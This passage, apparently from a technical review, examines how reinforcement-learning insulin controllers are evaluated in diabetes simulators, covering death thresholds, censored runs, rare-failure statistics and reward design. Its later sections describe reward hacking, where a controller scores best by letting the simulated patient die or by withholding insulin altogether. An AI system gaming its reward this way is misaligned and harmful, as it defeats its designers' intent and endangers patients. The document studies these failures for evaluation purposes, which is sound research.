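|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | below 5 | alive | alive | alive | alive | 100% |
| Emerson and colleagues | below 10 or above 1,000 | alive | alive | dead | alive | 75% |
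| Kwon and colleagues | below 10 or above 600 | alive | alive | dead | dead | 50% |
| Timms and colleagues | below 40 or above 600 | alive | dead | dead | dead | 25% |
| Basu and colleagues | below 70 or above 200 | dead | dead | dead | dead | 0% |

The same four runs give survival rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the glucose threshold used to define death. Readers can't convert one rate into another, because a count of falls below 40 does not show how many would have continued to 10. An evaluator can avoid the problem by letting each run continue to the most extreme threshold and recording when glucose first crosses each of the others. Readers can then apply whichever definition they need.

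Basu and colleagues' labels are the most misleading, because the "deaths" they count are ordinary high and low readings. The 2019 clinical targets allow almost six hours a day above 180 mg/dL and nearly an hour below 70, so someone who met them all could "die" several times a day. They say that the original simulator ended runs at 70 and 350, and that they lowered the upper limit to keep the search space small. This is a reasonable simplification for a training exercise, which in their case used one virtual adult and a sensor without noise.

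The sensor limit of 40 mg/dL is a poor marker of death too, although Emerson and colleagues rightly describe glucose below it as life-threatening. In NICE-SUGAR, nearly two thirds of the intensive care patients whose glucose fell to 40 mg/dL or lower survived.

Run length also affects survival. Timms and colleagues simulated single days, 1,500 for each of 20 virtual patients. One of their reinforcement learning (RL) controllers, PPO, had a death rate of 2.79% in adults. If the risk were the same every day, about 25% of ten-day runs would end in death. The real figure could be lower, because the runs began at different glucose levels and an unsafe starting level may have caused some of the deaths.

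Fox and colleagues found 20 failures in 9,000 ten-day runs of one controller and 5 in the same number of three-day runs. They concluded that longer runs have a higher failure rate, but the daily rates are close, at about one failure in 4,500 days and one in 5,400. Reports should therefore give death rates per patient-day or patient-year as well as per run.

### Rescue carbohydrate

Fox and colleagues' virtual patients cannot eat in response to low glucose. A person who is awake usually would, which is why the researchers call their catastrophic failures serious but "manageable". For the virtual adult in the earlier dosing example, a treatment of 15 g of carbohydrate offsets about 1.5 units of insulin and raises glucose by about 54 mg/dL, so it could take this adult from 45 to 99 mg/dL. Offsetting the dose-stacking error in that example, an extra 4.1 units, would take about 41 g, or nearly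 three treatments. A simulation without rescue counts both errors as deaths if glucose falls far enough, although the one that a single treatment could correct would often be a minor incident in daily life.

Other simulators make rescue too reliable. In Kwon and colleagues' version, the patient accepts any recommended meal when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, even if the last meal was minutes ago. Li and colleagues let a language-model controller request carbohydrate itself. In one of their cases, a simulated nine-year-old girl had a sensor reading of about 94 mg/dL. The controller requested a finger-prick check, which gave 50, and responded with 12 g of fast carbohydrate. Requesting the check was a good decision, but in real life somebody would have to prick the girl's finger and give her the sugar, which would not happen if she were asleep and her parents did not hear the alarm.

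Running the same trial with no rescue and with immediate rescue gives a range for the effect of eating. A more realistic third version would allow rescue only after a delay and when the patient is awake or woken by an alarm. Every controller in a comparison needs the same access to carbohydrate. Otherwise, a controller that can request sugar may look better at dosing insulin than it is.

### What real deaths depend on

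Leaving out rescue makes simulated deaths too common, but other omissions make them too rare, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Low glucose can disturb the heart's rhythm, so it can kill at levels well above 10 mg/dL. Alcohol reduces the liver's ability to release glucose and makes the warning signs harder to notice. People may also sleep through those signs, and someone who lives alone has nobody to call an ambulance. Two of Li and colleagues' 32 scenarios include alcohol's delayed effects on glucose, but their simulation does not model consciousness, which alcohol also affects. With a death threshold of 10 mg/dL, a virtual patient who spends three hours of the night at 35 mg/dL survives, but a real person might not.

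The equations are also least reliable where researchers use them to define death, because nobody can take volunteers down to 10 mg/dL to check them. In Kwon and colleagues' model, the brain removes the same amount of glucose from the blood every minute, whether the level is 100 or 10, which a real brain could not do once the glucose ran out. This constant loss can carry the calculated level below zero, which is one reason the program needs its guard. *Beyond Expectation* (2026), a paper on training controllers to avoid rare bad outcomes, describes a virtual adult whose glucose heads to zero as having "fatal hypoglycemia". The run is good evidence that the controller gave far too much insulin, but it does not show whether or when a person would have died.

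The usual high-glucose thresholds for death do not account for the main danger, diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA). The equations do not model ketones, so a simulated patient whose insulin stops can die only if glucose exceeds a threshold of 600 or 1,000 mg/dL, whereas real people can develop DKA at much lower levels. A high survival rate in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that a controller gives enough insulin.

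### Stand-ins for severe hypoglycaemia

A glucose equation cannot show whether someone needs another person's help, so an evaluator has to choose a stand-in for severe hypoglycaemia. The simplest is any reading below 54 mg/dL, which Emerson et al. and Kwon et al. both call "severe".

Requiring a low to last a minimum time makes the count a better proxy for severe hypoglycaemia, because an hour at 36 mg/dL is more likely to leave someone needing help than a few minutes at 53. Trials with sensors commonly count an event only if glucose stays below 54 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes. A stricter rule might require 30 minutes below 40. Suppose a virtual patient has three lows in a month: 10 minutes at 50 mg/dL, 40 minutes at 48 and an hour at 36. Counting any reading below 54 gives three events, the 15-minute rule gives two and the stricter rule gives one. We do not know which count is closest to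 the number of times a real person would have needed help.

The rule also has to define when an event ends. If glucose hovers around 54, it can cross that threshold several times, so a single low looks like several events. To prevent this, the rule can require 15 minutes at 70 or above before a new event can begin. As with other measures of harm, the calculation should use true glucose.

A simulated stand-in for severe hypoglycaemia can come closer to the clinical meaning if it accounts for the circumstances of each low. For example, an evaluator could count only lows below 54 mg/dL that last 30 minutes with no rescue, and report those during sleeping hours separately. The rate would still not predict how many severe events real users will have, but it can be used to compare controllers on the same virtual patients. The comparison is more convincing if the same controller does better under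 several thresholds and durations.

### When a run ends early

A death removes the rest of the run from the data, which can make a dangerous controller look good. Suppose a patient dies three days into a planned ten-day run, having spent 2.4 days in range. Time in range (TIR) is 80% of the three observed days but 24% of the ten planned days.

Wang and Gu (2024), in *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested their controller on one virtual adult, using Basu and colleagues' modified simulator and thresholds. They report that it kept glucose in the target range for 85.62% of the total test time, but note that almost all of their runs ended early because a meal sent glucose up sharply. The virtual adult thus "died" above 200 mg/dL in almost every run, and the average excluded the hours after the meal, which are the hardest to control.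 In their abstract, they nonetheless suggest that the work may help improve the survival of people with diabetes.

Dividing everything by planned time creates the opposite problem for measures of harm, because an early death improves them. If the patient who died after three days had spent 5% of that time below 70 mg/dL, the figure over ten days would be 1.5%, within the 4% limit. Even the 5% is too low, because the run stopped while glucose was still falling. With a death threshold of 70 mg/dL, time below range (TBR) is close to zero for any controller, since the first low reading ends the run.

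Different measures therefore need different treatment:

| Measure | What to do with a run that ends in death |
|---|---|
| Survival | Count the death, and record the patient, the time and whether glucose was low or high |
| TIR | Divide by planned time, so that the time after death counts as out of range |
| TBR and time below 54 mg/dL | Divide by observed time, and print the number of deaths beside the result |
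| Mean glucose and coefficient of variation (CV) | Use observed time, and do not rank controllers on these if their death rates differ |

Excluding the runs that ended early is worse than any of these choices, because it removes the patients the controller harmed. The evaluator should fix the planned length and the death threshold before the first run, and compare deaths before other outcomes.

Some studies already publish part of the information readers need. *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control for Networked Artificial Pancreas* (2026) reports an "episode completion fraction", the actual length of a run divided by its planned length, which would be 30% in the ten-day example. The study treats training as unsuccessful if the fraction falls below 90%. That threshold is too lenient for a safety test, because a simulated patient who died 44 hours into one of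 the study's 48-hour runs would pass.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reports both TIR and the share of runs that ended with glucose below 10 or above 600 mg/dL. It compares controllers trained on raw records with controllers trained on records converted to regular time steps. Only training on the raw records consistently improved both outcomes.

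TIR can be a poor guide to deaths. In Timms and colleagues' simulated adolescents, two RL controllers, PPO and TD3, had similar TIRs of 63.7% and 61.0%, but 4.9% of PPO's one-day runs ended in death, compared with 25.6% of TD3's. Rule-based dosing with perfect carbohydrate counts had a TIR of 71.4% and no deaths.

### The Emerson study

The study that best shows why an evaluator needs several outcomes is by Emerson and colleagues, who released it in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2023.

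The study compared three offline RL methods, which learn from another controller's records, with two other controllers on the 30 simglucose patients. BCQ keeps to doses similar to those in the records, CQL lowers its estimates of how well unfamiliar doses will work, and TD3-BC is partly trained to copy the recorded doses. The other two were a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) algorithm, tuned separately for each patient, and SAC-RNN, an online RL method that learns by trial and error on the simulator. All five controlled only background insulin, and a standard formula calculated the mealtime doses.

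For each patient, the offline methods learned from the equivalent of 208 days of PID control, with random variation added to the doses. The researchers trained each method three times per patient and tested each result on three ten-day runs, for a total of 270 test runs per method.

| Controller | TIR | TBR | CV | Runs ending in death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ (offline) | 65.8% | 1.0% | 35.1% | 0% |
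| CQL (offline) | 56.2% | 0.1% | 30.3% | 0% |
| TD3-BC (offline) | 65.3% | 0.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| SAC-RNN (online) | 34.9% | 4.1% | 29.6% | 13.3% |
| PID | 61.6% | 0.4% | 33.5% | 0% |
| Clinical target | above 70% | under 4% | under 36% | 0% |

SAC-RNN had the best CV of the five, well inside the target, and missed the TBR target by only 0.1 percentage points, about a minute and a half a day. Yet 13.3% of its runs, about 36 of the 270, ended in simulated death. The death rate was 6.6% in adults, 13.3% in adolescents and 20.0% in children.

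The CV, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, looked good because glucose was high. Patients spent 61.0% of the time above 180 mg/dL. A standard deviation of 60 mg/dL gives a CV of 40% when the mean is 150 mg/dL but only 27% when it is 220 mg/dL. TBR looked acceptable partly because a fatal low is short. A two-hour fall from 70 to 10 mg/dL takes up only 0.8% of a ten-day run, and no more time below range is counted after the patient dies.

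In this case, anyone who looked at the TIR of 34.9% would have seen that something was wrong. Timms and colleagues' TD3 controller had a much better TIR but still failed in a quarter of its runs.

The 13.3% figure applies to one way of training and choosing a controller, so it is weak evidence about RL in general. Emerson and colleagues tested SAC-RNN as it stood at the end of training. Fox and colleagues, whose design they adapted, saved a version after each round of training and used separate validation runs to pick one. When Fox and colleagues used the last version instead, almost half of their test runs failed. Nearly a fifth failed when they chose the version with the lowest average risk, and 0.07% failed when they first discarded any version that let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL. Emerson and colleagues justify using the last version by arguing that a controller in daily use would keep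 adapting to its patient. Their result is more relevant to a controller that keeps learning, while Fox and colleagues' results are more relevant to one that developers check and then freeze.

None of the offline methods or PID had a death, so the other outcomes have to separate them. TD3-BC had 3.7 points more TIR than PID, or about 53 minutes a day, with slightly less time below range. BCQ had the highest TIR, but more than twice PID's TBR. CQL had the least time below range and gave up 5.4 points of TIR compared with PID. TD3-BC has the best claim overall, and its advantage was largest in children:

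| TIR / TBR | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 72.6% / 0.1% | 64.9% / 1.6% | 56.9% / 1.2% |
| CQL | 62.5% / 0.0% | 56.1% / 0.1% | 44.2% / 0.3% |
| TD3-BC | 70.0% / 0.1% | 62.0% / 0.1% | 60.1% / 0.3% |
| SAC-RNN | 42.5% / 5.1% | 25.9% / 2.7% | 37.3% / 4.0% |
| PID | 65.8% / 0.0% | 60.6% / 0.1% | 54.2% / 1.7% |

Each age group has ten patients, so PID's three group averages should average to its overall result of 61.6%, but they average to 60.2%. TD3-BC's lead over PID is nearly the same whichever figures are used. Emerson and colleagues acknowledge that TD3-BC received carbohydrate information that PID did not, which may account for part of the lead.

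In harder tests, TD3-BC still did well when virtual patients overestimated their carbohydrate by 40%, with TBR 0.6 points lower than PID's, but missing sensor data lowered its TIR by up to 7.3 points. The largest losses came when it learned from a badly tuned PID controller. When the 20th-best PID settings replaced the best, TD3-BC's TIR fell by 13.2 points and its TBR rose by 8.1 points, to roughly twice the recommended limit. It still did better than the controller it had learned from, but the safety of an offline method may depend on the quality of the records used to train it.

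In Li and colleagues' November 2026 test, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 97.3 out of 100 on the low-glucose part of the Composite Continuous Glucose Monitoring Index (COGI). That corresponds to about 0.4% of time below 70 mg/dL, provided no run went above 15%, where the score reaches its minimum. Their metrics include neither deaths nor the lowest glucose in each run, and their averages cover only completed runs. The result is encouraging for ordinary lows, but it cannot be compared with SAC-RNN's 13.3%.

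## How many simulated days a safety claim needs

Several of the controllers described so far had no simulated deaths. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the test was and how many different patients it included. In 2020, Fox and colleagues tested a controller that failed 20 times in their full set of runs but never in a subset covering more than 12 simulated years.

### Twelve years without a failure

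The researchers trained the controller three times for each of the 30 simglucose patients, using a different random seed each time. The training seed sets the network's starting values and the random events during training. They tested each of the 90 networks on 100 ten-day runs, using new seeds to generate the meals and sensor noise. Each simulated day, the patient had a 95% chance of eating each main meal and a 30% chance of eating each of three snacks, at varying times and in varying amounts. As before, a failure means glucose below 5 mg/dL.

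The full test therefore had 30 × 3 × 100 = 9,000 runs, which is 90,000 days, or about 246 patient-years. Twenty failures is 0.22% of runs, or about 8 failures per 100 patient-years.

The smaller set used only the first five test seeds, which gives 30 × 3 × 5 = 450 runs, or 12.3 patient-years. At the rate in the full test, 450 runs should contain one failure on average. The chance of seeing none is:

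(1 − 20 ÷ 9,000)^450 = 0.37

More than a third of tests this size would therefore miss the problem, and many published tests are shorter than 12 patient-years. In the Emerson study, for instance, each method had 270 ten-day runs, or 7.4 patient-years.

### The rule of three

A test with no failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If failures occur independently at a rate of r per patient-year, the chance of seeing none in T patient-years is e^(−rT). This chance drops to 5% when r × T reaches 3, so:

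upper limit = 3 ÷ (patient-years without a failure)

If the true rate were above this limit, a test of that length would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) derives the version for separate trials, in which the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. Medical researchers have used such limits for decades. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with warning that zero observed events does not mean zero risk.

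For the 12.3 patient-years in the smaller set, the limit is 3 ÷ 12.3 = 0.24 per patient-year, or 24 per 100 patient-years. The full test's rate of 8 per 100 is well below that, so the two results do not conflict. The offline methods in the Emerson study had no deaths, but over 7.4 patient-years that rules out only rates above about 41 per 100.

The table shows how much simulation an evaluator needs to rule out a given failure rate. The last column applies if one failure occurs.

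| Rate to rule out, per 100 patient-years | Patient-years needed, no failures | Equivalent in ten-day runs | Patient-years needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 550 | 24 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,100 | 47 |
| 5 | 60 | 2,200 | 95 |
| 1 | 300 | 11,000 | 470 |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 110,000 | 4,700 |

Participants in the DCCT died at a rate of about 0.12 per 100 patient-years, close to the figure in the bottom row. Simulated failures and real deaths are different events, but a developer who wants to call simulated failures "as rare as deaths" must simulate thousands of patient-years, far more than any trial of a new controller in people could provide. The evaluator should fix the length of the test in advance, because stopping as soon as the figures look good makes the limit too low.

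Comparing two controllers takes even longer. An evaluator needs roughly 590 patient-years for each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting that one halves the other's failure rate, from 8 to 4 per 100 patient-years.

Computing time is usually manageable. The simulations in *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) ran 72,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a patient-year takes about seven minutes and 300 patient-years take a day and a half. Controllers that do a lot of calculation are slower. The controller in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes 0.156 seconds per decision. With a decision every five minutes, a patient-year takes 4.6 hours and 300 patient-years take 57 days,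 unless the evaluator divides the work among several machines. The main test in that paper covered 64,296 simulated minutes, or about 45 days, and even a test of that length with no failures would be compatible with a failure every fortnight.

### Rates per run and per patient-year

Fox and colleagues saw 5 failures in 9,000 three-day runs, a quarter of the earlier count, mostly because the runs were shorter. These runs total only 74 patient-years, so the failure rate is about 7 per 100 patient-years, compared with 8 before. At the earlier rate, 74 patient-years would have produced six failures, so shorter exposure explains 14 of the 15 fewer failures, and chance could easily explain the remaining one. The 95% confidence interval for the long runs, about 5 to 13 per 100 patient-years, lies within the interval for the short runs, about 2 to 16.

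Long runs are still useful because some faults take days to develop, and because failure times show whether the risk rises during a run.

### Why more seeds do not replace more patients

The calculations so far assume that every patient-year carries the same risk, but failures cluster in a few virtual patients. Fox and colleagues name two children, one adolescent and one adult as the most prone to failure. The adult, a 68-year-old labelled adult#009, had the highest failure rate in experiment after experiment.

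The 20 failures are not broken down by patient. Each patient had 300 runs, or 8.2 patient-years. If all 20 failures came equally from these four patients, each of the four would have a rate of about 61 per 100 patient-years and the other 26 would have a rate of zero, so the average of 8 would not be close to any patient's rate.

Clustering also makes the test less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates the sample a study needs. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the formula:

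design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of runs per patient, and the ICC (intracluster correlation coefficient) is the share of variation in the outcome that comes from differences between patients. If four patients account for every failure, the ICC is 0.0145. With 300 runs per patient, even this small ICC gives a design effect of 1 + 299 × 0.0145 = 5.3. The 9,000 runs then estimate the average failure rate only as precisely as 1,690 independent runs would, and the margin of error is 2.3 times as wide as it would be if all 9,000 were independent.

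An evaluator who can afford three times as many runs could spend them on more seeds or on more patients:

| Test | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 patients, 300 runs each | 9,000 | 1,690 |
| 30 patients, 900 runs each | 27,000 | 1,930 |
| 90 patients, 300 runs each | 27,000 | 5,070 |

Extra seeds add little because a new seed changes the meals and the sensor noise but not the patient's physiology. *Pre-Ramadan time-below-range stratifies the simulated pump basal-rate dose–response during Ramadan fasting*, a study on the same 30 patients, describes each one as a fixed parameter set. Fixed parameters are useful for comparing insulin doses in the same patient, but they limit what the test can show about everyone else. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all members of a cluster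 are identical and measuring more than one of them adds nothing.

The rule of three also applies to patients. If none of 30 virtual patients ever fails, up to 3 ÷ 30, or one in ten, of the population they represent could still be prone to failure, however many seeds the evaluator runs. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes 300 patients in the original UVA/Padova population, for which the limit would be one in a hundred. Both figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the virtual patients are a fair sample of real people.

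Consistent results across training seeds can also be misleading. For FOCOPS, one of the algorithms that Kwon and colleagues tested, TIR on the training patient had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points between training runs, but TIR fell by almost 13 points on new patients. More training seeds would have made the training patient's result more precise without revealing this drop.

Large counts can also come from a small number of people. Screven and colleagues compared two versions of Trio's code on 736,480 function calls, all from eight users. Only 184,765 of those calls were to the function that sets the dose. If that function ran every five minutes, its calls cover about 640 days, or 1.8 patient-years.

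Zhang and colleagues report the most affected patients separately, which more studies should do. Their controller met the clinical target for time below 70 mg/dL, with an average of 3.8% across ten virtual patients. But the worst-affected fifth, which is two patients, averaged 11.0%, or more than two and a half hours a day. When 5% of sensor readings went missing at random, the overall average rose to 9.2% and that of the worst fifth to 37.4%. In an alternative version, a trained policy suggested doses to consider. This version reduced the worst fifth's average from 11.0% to 6.7%, but its overall average was slightly higher at 4.0%, so an evaluator who saw only the overall averages would have preferred the more dangerous version.

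Their significance tests, however, treat ten patients with three seeds each as 30 separate observations. With this method, the controller's advantage over SAC, a reinforcement learning method, in time below range was only just significant (p = 0.048). Averaging each patient's three results first would leave ten observations, and the advantage might well no longer be significant.

Making new virtual patients is hard because a person's parameters have to be consistent with each other. O'Kelly and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ten patients in each age group and drew a million new ones from it. About 40% quickly developed dangerously low glucose without any insulin or food. The researchers then settled for varying the existing patients' parameters slightly, within a tenth of the range in each age group. These near-copies test whether a controller is sensitive to small changes but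 do little to widen the population.

### Choosing the version to test

Training a controller produces many versions, and which one the developers keep can matter more than the training method. Fox and colleagues trained their main controller for 300 rounds (epochs) of 20 simulated days each, and ran each version on ten days of validation data. The last version failed in almost half of test runs. Among the versions that kept glucose between 30 and 1,000 mg/dL in validation, the one with the lowest average risk failed in only 0.07% of test runs.

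Choosing versions by average risk alone left nearly a fifth of test runs failing, because a brief, extreme low barely changes a ten-day average. Half an hour at 20 mg/dL accounts for 6 of 2,880 readings. Each of those 6 scores 211 on the Magni scale, but together they add only 0.44 to an average that was typically around 6 in this study. A version could easily offset that increase by controlling glucose a little better after meals.

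The limit of 30 mg/dL works well partly because glucose falls below 30 more often than below 5, so the limit catches near misses and gives an earlier warning. A version that fails once in 100 days has about a 90% chance of getting through ten days of validation without failing, so a filter based on failures alone would pass most such versions.

Even so, the 0.07% applies to a procedure for producing controllers, and a patient would use only one of them. The researchers tested each network for 1,000 days, or 2.7 patient-years. If one network had no failures in that time, the rule of three would exclude only failure rates above about 110 per 100 patient-years, or just over one a year. A developer who plans to release one network has to run the long test on that network.

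The researchers also tried keeping only the best of each patient's three networks, again judged on validation data. The failure rate fell from 0.07% (six of 9,000 runs) to zero in the remaining 3,000 runs. Picking one network per patient at random would also have avoided all six failures about 9% of the time, or more often if several came from the same network. The selection probably helped, but this result is weak evidence that it removed the problem.

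Any later change to a controller can change its failure rate. The controller with 20 failures began as a network trained on another patient of the same age group, then adapted to its new patient. Its failure rate was zero before it adapted, 0.5% after five epochs and 0.22% at the end. Fox and colleagues suggest that adaptation may have made it dose too aggressively. If a controller keeps learning, a long record from before an update is weak evidence that the current version is safe.

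Screven and colleagues propose that the safety record of old software can be applied to an updated version if the two produce nearly the same glucose. Their main criterion is that at least 99% of paired glucose values fall in the two mildest zones of the Parkes error grid, which sorts pairs by how much the difference between the values would matter clinically. This is a sensible check on everyday control, but the remaining 1% of a year is 88 hours, and a fatal low can take three hours. The criterion therefore cannot show that an update has left the rate of rare failures unchanged.

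### Searching for failures

Most randomly simulated days are uneventful. *Importance sampling* simulates dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then corrects for the difference. Suppose very large dinners happen on 1% of nights and cause most lows. The evaluator simulates them on 20% of nights and counts each resulting low as one twentieth of an event. The estimated rate is still right on average, but it is based on many more lows.

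O'Kelly and colleagues applied this to the night after an evening meal, with meal sizes and fasting times from a US nutrition survey. Their program simulated 1,000 nights at a time, picked out the 1% with the lowest glucose and shifted its sampling towards similar nights. For one child, one adolescent and one adult, it found 2 to 10 times as many lows as random sampling. They report that the variance of the estimates fell by a factor of two to four. That is equivalent to two to four times as many random runs, a smaller gain than the roughly tenfold saving reported in the abstract.

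The method can also miss some causes of lows. The program came to concentrate on overeating, so it would rarely have simulated nights when something else went wrong. If many lows occur on such nights, the estimate can be too small and still look precise.

Other researchers look for failures without estimating how often they occur. Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues, in *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, tested the software of an overnight controller that was then in clinical trials. They searched for meals, boluses and sensor errors that would produce ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, and managed to produce eight. In one case the controller restarted background insulin while glucose was below 70 mg/dL. In another, the patient's glucose went low with the controller on but would have stayed above 80 mg/dL with it off.

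These discoveries are useful to a designer, but they do not give a failure rate, because the program could choose an error of up to 20 mg/dL in either direction for every reading, and real sensor errors rarely follow such patterns. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say that designers need to know how likely each violation is before deciding what to fix. An unsuccessful search does not prove safety either. In about 750 simulations, the controller never gave extra insulin at or below 80 mg/dL. Because the program drew its scenarios at random, the rule of three applies, and up to 0.4% of the scenarios it could have drawn might still cause this violation.

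Evaluators can also inject faults directly. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022) does this because harmful events were too rare in ordinary simulation to test a controller thoroughly. Its 882 simulations combine 14 fault scenarios with nine start times and durations and seven starting glucose levels. Dividing the harmful events by the simulated time would greatly overstate the everyday rate, since every run contains a fault. The evaluator needs a separate estimate of how often each fault occurs:

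failure rate = sum over faults of (faults per patient-year × chance that the fault causes a failure)

If a sensor fault happens twice a year and causes a failure 5% of the time, it contributes 10 failures per 100 patient-years. The fault's frequency has to come from the records of real devices. The stress tests of Naik and colleagues, which resemble those that developers show regulators before a human trial, also have to be combined with frequencies from such records. They test whether a controller copes with a background insulin rate set 25% too high, but not how often people have such a setting.

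Some recent work trains an adversary, a second program that learns to disturb the controller as harmfully as it can. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies this approach to choosing mealtime doses in the UVA/Padova simulator. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) points out, for treatment policies in general, that an adversary may fail to find the worst disturbance, so a policy's performance against it is an optimistic estimate of the true worst case.

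Once developers have corrected a failure found by a search, the scenarios that exposed it belong to the training data. If the corrected controller passes them, that shows only that the correction works on those scenarios. To claim a failure rate for the corrected controller, the evaluator has to freeze it and restart the count of patient-years, with new seeds and, where possible, new patients.

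## Training a controller on the score that judges it

Developers who train a controller by reinforcement learning must choose a reward for it to maximise, and an obvious choice is the measure evaluators will later use. Training then keeps any change in dosing that raises the score, even if it harms the patient. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a program does well on its reward but badly at what its designers wanted.

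### When simulated death raises the score

Fox and colleagues set the reward at each five-minute step to minus the Magni risk. Risk is never below zero, so the reward is never above it. The program adds up all future rewards with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step count 1% less than the one before. If the average risk is 10, staying alive is worth:

−10 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ...) = −10 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = −1,000

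No rewards follow the end of a run, so ending it at once gives a total reward of about 0. The controller can end a run early only by pushing glucose past the threshold for simulated death, so under this reward scheme the highest-scoring policy is to let the simulated patient die.

The fall in glucose before death also adds to the penalty, which narrows the gap between the scores for dying and surviving. If glucose drops steadily from 120 to 10 mg/dL over an hour, the risk adds up to about 900, so a controller with an average risk of 10 would gain almost nothing by letting the patient die. But controllers do much worse early in training. At an average risk of 50, keeping the patient alive scores −5,000, far worse than a quick death.

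To remove this incentive, Fox and colleagues subtracted 100,000 from the reward whenever glucose went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. This penalty is larger than any loss possible while the patient is alive, since even glucose stuck at 10 mg/dL, where Magni risk is about 400, would give a total reward of only −40,000. They trained controllers for six virtual patients with and without the penalty. Failures, meaning glucose below 5 mg/dL, fell from 4.2% of runs without it to 0.2% with it.

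The penalty also allowed a new fault. One of the six, a 19-year-old labelled adolescent#002, can go ten days without insulin in the simulator and stay below 1,000 mg/dL. Training for this patient reliably settled on giving no insulin, which avoids the penalty at both the low and high glucose limits, although the simulator's settings put the patient's normal need at 62 units a day. Glucose was above 180 mg/dL 97% of the time, yet every such run counts as a survival. A real person with type 1 diabetes would probably develop DKA within days. Because adolescent#002 is also one of the four patients most prone to failure, part of the drop from 4.2% to 0.2% may come from a patient whom the controller had stopped treating.

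Starting from a network already trained on another patient solved this problem, and adolescent#002's time above 180 mg/dL fell to 39.2%. For these adapted controllers, Fox and colleagues dropped the penalty and added 100 to every reward. With an average risk of 10, each step alive gives a reward of +90, or 9,000 in total, which the controller loses if the patient dies. But when Magni risk exceeds 100, below about 36 mg/dL and above about 570, each step's reward is negative again, so ending the run increases the total reward unless glucose is likely to recover. The adapted controllers had 20 failures in 9,000 runs, compared with six for those trained from scratch with the penalty. The missing penalty may have contributed, but the two groups also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

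Discounting also means that training does little to discourage harm that builds up over days. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward six hours away counts about half as much as one now, a reward a day away 6%, and a reward two days away 0.3%. That suits insulin, because most of a dose has gone after five hours.

### Weights, penalties and limits

Developers have three main ways to build safety into training: weights within one reward, a large penalty for death, and an explicit limit on harm. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the reward is one point for each reading in range, out of 2,880 in ten days. A cautious controller keeps glucose in range 70% of the time and scores 2,016 points per run. An aggressive one manages 75% and scores 2,160, but kills the patient in one run out of 1,000. A death loses about half a run's points on average, which lowers the average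 score by only about one point. The aggressive controller therefore averages 143 points more per run, even though its death rate is nearly 4 per 100 patient-years, about 30 times the rate in the DCCT.

Adding a penalty of 100,000 points for each death comes to 100 points per run over 1,000 runs, and the aggressive controller still wins by 43. The penalty would have to exceed 143,000 to reverse the order. A terminal penalty is therefore one more weight in the reward, and enough extra time in range can offset deaths. Developers can raise the penalty, but Fox and colleagues blame the large gap between the penalty and ordinary rewards for the adolescent#002 controller's early decision to give no insulin.

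*Constrained reinforcement learning*, the approach behind the algorithms that Kwon and colleagues tested, removes harm from the reward and instead limits the expected amount of harm. No amount of time in range can make up for breaking the limit, and the designer can state it in clinical units, such as 1% of time below 54 mg/dL. The weakness is that the expected amount is an average over runs, so it can hide rare but severe harm. Suppose a controller causes no lows in 990 runs of ten days, but in each of the other ten it holds the patient at 30 mg/dL for five hours. Five hours is 2.1% of a run, so the average over all 1,000 runs is 0.02%. The controller meets the 1% limit while causing 36 potentially fatal episodes per 100 patient-years.

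Applying the limit to the worst 1% of runs would catch this controller, because its ten bad runs average 2.1%. But that average would come from only ten of 1,000 runs, so training would need far more simulated runs for a reliable estimate. The limit also covers only the patients used in training, as Kwon and colleagues' results on new patients showed.

| Method | What the designer sets | What it still permits |
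|---|---|---|
| Weights in one reward | How much benefit offsets a given harm | Any harm that brings enough benefit |
| Terminal penalty | The price of crossing a death threshold | Anything short of the threshold, and rare deaths if the gain is large enough |
| Limit on average cost | The highest acceptable average | Rare disasters, or harm concentrated in a few patients |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only replace the difficulty of designing a reward with that of choosing the constraints and their weights. They are right, but constraints can still help because clinicians already have limits for time below range, whereas there is no agreement on how many points to deduct for a death.

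Developers can also restrict the doses themselves. Fox and colleagues capped each five-minute dose at roughly one normal meal bolus for that patient, and mapped half of the network's output range to zero insulin. When they removed the zero-insulin half for one virtual child, failures rose from none to 6.6% of runs. Such a cap works even if the reward is wrong, but it protects only against overdoses. Stopping a controller from withholding insulin for days would require a separate minimum.

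### A reward that counts money

AI researchers now use simulated diabetes as a standard test of reward hacking. The task goes back to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who studied it alongside traffic control and pandemic policy. In the version Laidlaw and colleagues use, the controller trains on a proxy reward, which counts the cost of treatment. The researchers then judge it on a "true" reward that it never receives during training, the negative of the Magni risk.

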